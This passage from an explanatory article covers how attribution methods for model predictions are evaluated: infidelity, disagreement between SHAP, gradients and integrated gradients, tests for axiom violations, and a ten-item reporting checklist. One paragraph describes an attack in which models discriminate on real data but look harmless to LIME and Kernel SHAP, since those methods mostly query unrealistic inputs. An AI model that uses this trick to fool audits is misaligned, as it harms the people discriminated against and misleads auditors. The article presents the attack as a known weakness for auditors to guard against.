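Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, and $\phi$ contains the scores per unit of change. For features that are 0 or 1, with a baseline of 0, these are the ordinary scores. In the three-condition loan model, removing one or more features lowers the output by 1. Four possible lists of scores have the following infidelities.

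| Scores | Remove all three | Remove one at random | Remove a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, 1/3 each | 0 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Banzhaf, 1/4 each | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Leave-one-out, 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1/2 each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A different list is best in each column. The last column weights all eight subsets equally, including the empty one, and its best list is 1/2 for each feature, which matches none of the three standard scores.

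Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. For very small changes to one feature, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If the only change replaces the whole input with the baseline, every complete method has an infidelity of zero. The Shapley value has the lowest infidelity when the changes follow Kernel SHAP's weights and its constraint on the total. Infidelity can therefore show how well scores describe the effects of the chosen changes, but not which changes to choose. For this reason, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the distribution of changes in the measure's definition.

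Yeh and colleagues tested explanations on models whose correct explanation was known. They placed photos of birds and frogs beside captions and trained one model to rely only on the photo and another only on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half of the image the model used. They were right 88% of the time with scores that minimized infidelity, but only 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, its smoothed version or integrated gradients. However, infidelity here was the error in predicting how the model's output changes when one half of the image is removed, which is what the participants had to judge.

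### Two methods can differ without either failing

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For the methods that use sampling, they either increased the sample until the explanations settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommends, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

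The methods disagreed severely on news texts, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions held the same word. This measure is strict, though. If one method puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every other word moves down one position and the agreement is zero, even though the two lists share 10 of their 11 words.

Methods can disagree even on a simple linear model. For $f=10x+y$, with $x=0.1$, $y=5$ and a baseline of zero, the gradient is 10 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, so it ranks $x$ first. Gradient times input gives 1 and 5, so it ranks $y$ first. The gradient correctly describes the effect of raising each input by one unit, while gradient times input correctly divides the output of 6 between the inputs. The same split appeared on the tabular datasets, where gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated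 gradients and disagreed with the plain gradient.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their scores are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the model's training objective, so a developer can increase it deliberately. SHAP and integrated gradients also agreed perfectly on the one-feature loan models, where the applicant couldn't learn from either method whether a raise would help.

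In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses about resolving disagreements between explanation methods came from participants who either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no solution. Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and value functions, and then measures each method's error against a run with a larger sample. They count a difference as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

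### Tracing an erratic score to its cause

The same approach can distinguish an axiom violation from other causes of an erratic score. The tester changes only one setting at a time.

| Possible cause | What to try | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed baseline | Restore the old baseline. | The old scores return. |
| Too few samples | Use four times as many coalitions. | The spread between runs roughly halves, and the apparent failure shrinks into it. |
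| Unrealistic inputs | Fill in absent features from similar real cases. | The scores change substantially. |
| Axiom violation | Compute exact scores on a smaller problem. | The failure remains. |

To make the problem smaller, the tester can hold all but ten features at the applicant's values. That leaves 1,024 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. The exact scores will differ from those for the full problem, but a method that satisfies an axiom must satisfy it here too. Sampling error also cannot cause a failure, since no coalitions are left out.

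Suppose income scores 0.30 and debt scores 0.27, but the merged feature scores 0.50 instead of their sum, 0.57. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the gap of 0.07 has a standard deviation of 0.035, so the gap might be due to chance. Sampling four times as many coalitions would halve the gap's standard deviation to 0.017. If the gap stayed at 0.07, it would then be four standard deviations from zero, which is strong evidence of a violation.

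Testing more features produces more false alarms. Even if a method's exact values pass the merge test, noise in its estimates will produce gaps of more than two standard deviations in about 46 of 1,000 pairs. The tester should repeat the test on those pairs with a new seed.

Unrealistic inputs are harder to rule out because there are many ways to make a feature absent. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues checked their removal methods by removing the whole image and measuring how far the model's answers diverged from its answers to the question alone, with zero meaning identical answers. Blocking the model's attention to the image gave a divergence of 0.37, while replacing the image with black gave 2.72, so the model was still reacting to the black image.

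Some models are designed to behave differently on unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real data but appear harmless in LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations. The attack works because both methods query the model mostly on unrealistic combinations of feature values. Such a model could pass every query-only test in the first table.

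### A checklist for reporting the results

A reader can't run many of these checks without knowing how the scores were computed. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten items that any study using such scores should report.

| Item to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the exact output explained | Integrated gradients gave different results on BERT for probabilities and for the raw numbers behind them. |
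| 2. What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display | Whether integrated gradients passed the randomization test depended on keeping the signs. |
| 3. The baseline or background data | Zero can mean a black pixel in one program and a white pixel in another. |
| 4. The value function or the distribution of altered inputs | An unused copy of a coin can score 0 or 1/4. |
| 5. The path, or the rule for choosing coalitions | A sliding window can score interchangeable features differently. |
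| 6. The axioms that the method satisfies and those it does not | A reader may expect Banzhaf values to add up to the change in output. |
| 7. Sample sizes, random seeds and variation between runs | Income and debt may swap places in the next run. |
| 8. At least one randomization test, on the weights or the training labels | A heatmap may redraw the image whatever the network has learned. |
| 9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | A method may do well on only one kind of altered input. |
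| 10. Known failure modes that apply | A reader may not realize that correlated features affect the scores. |

In the ninth item, stability means that the scores change little when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues note that a method would be perfectly stable if it returned the same scores for every input, so a stability score is of little use without a measure of faithfulness. One measure of faithfulness may not be enough. Sarpong and Commey cite research by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

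For the sixth item, Sarpong and Commey provide a table of which axioms each method satisfies in its standard form, and warn that software may differ. The table lists Tree SHAP as satisfying implementation invariance, but the path-dependent mode that XGBoost uses violates it. A study that used these XGBoost scores and copied the entry would wrongly claim that they satisfy the axiom, so the sixth item should also include test results for the software that produced the scores.
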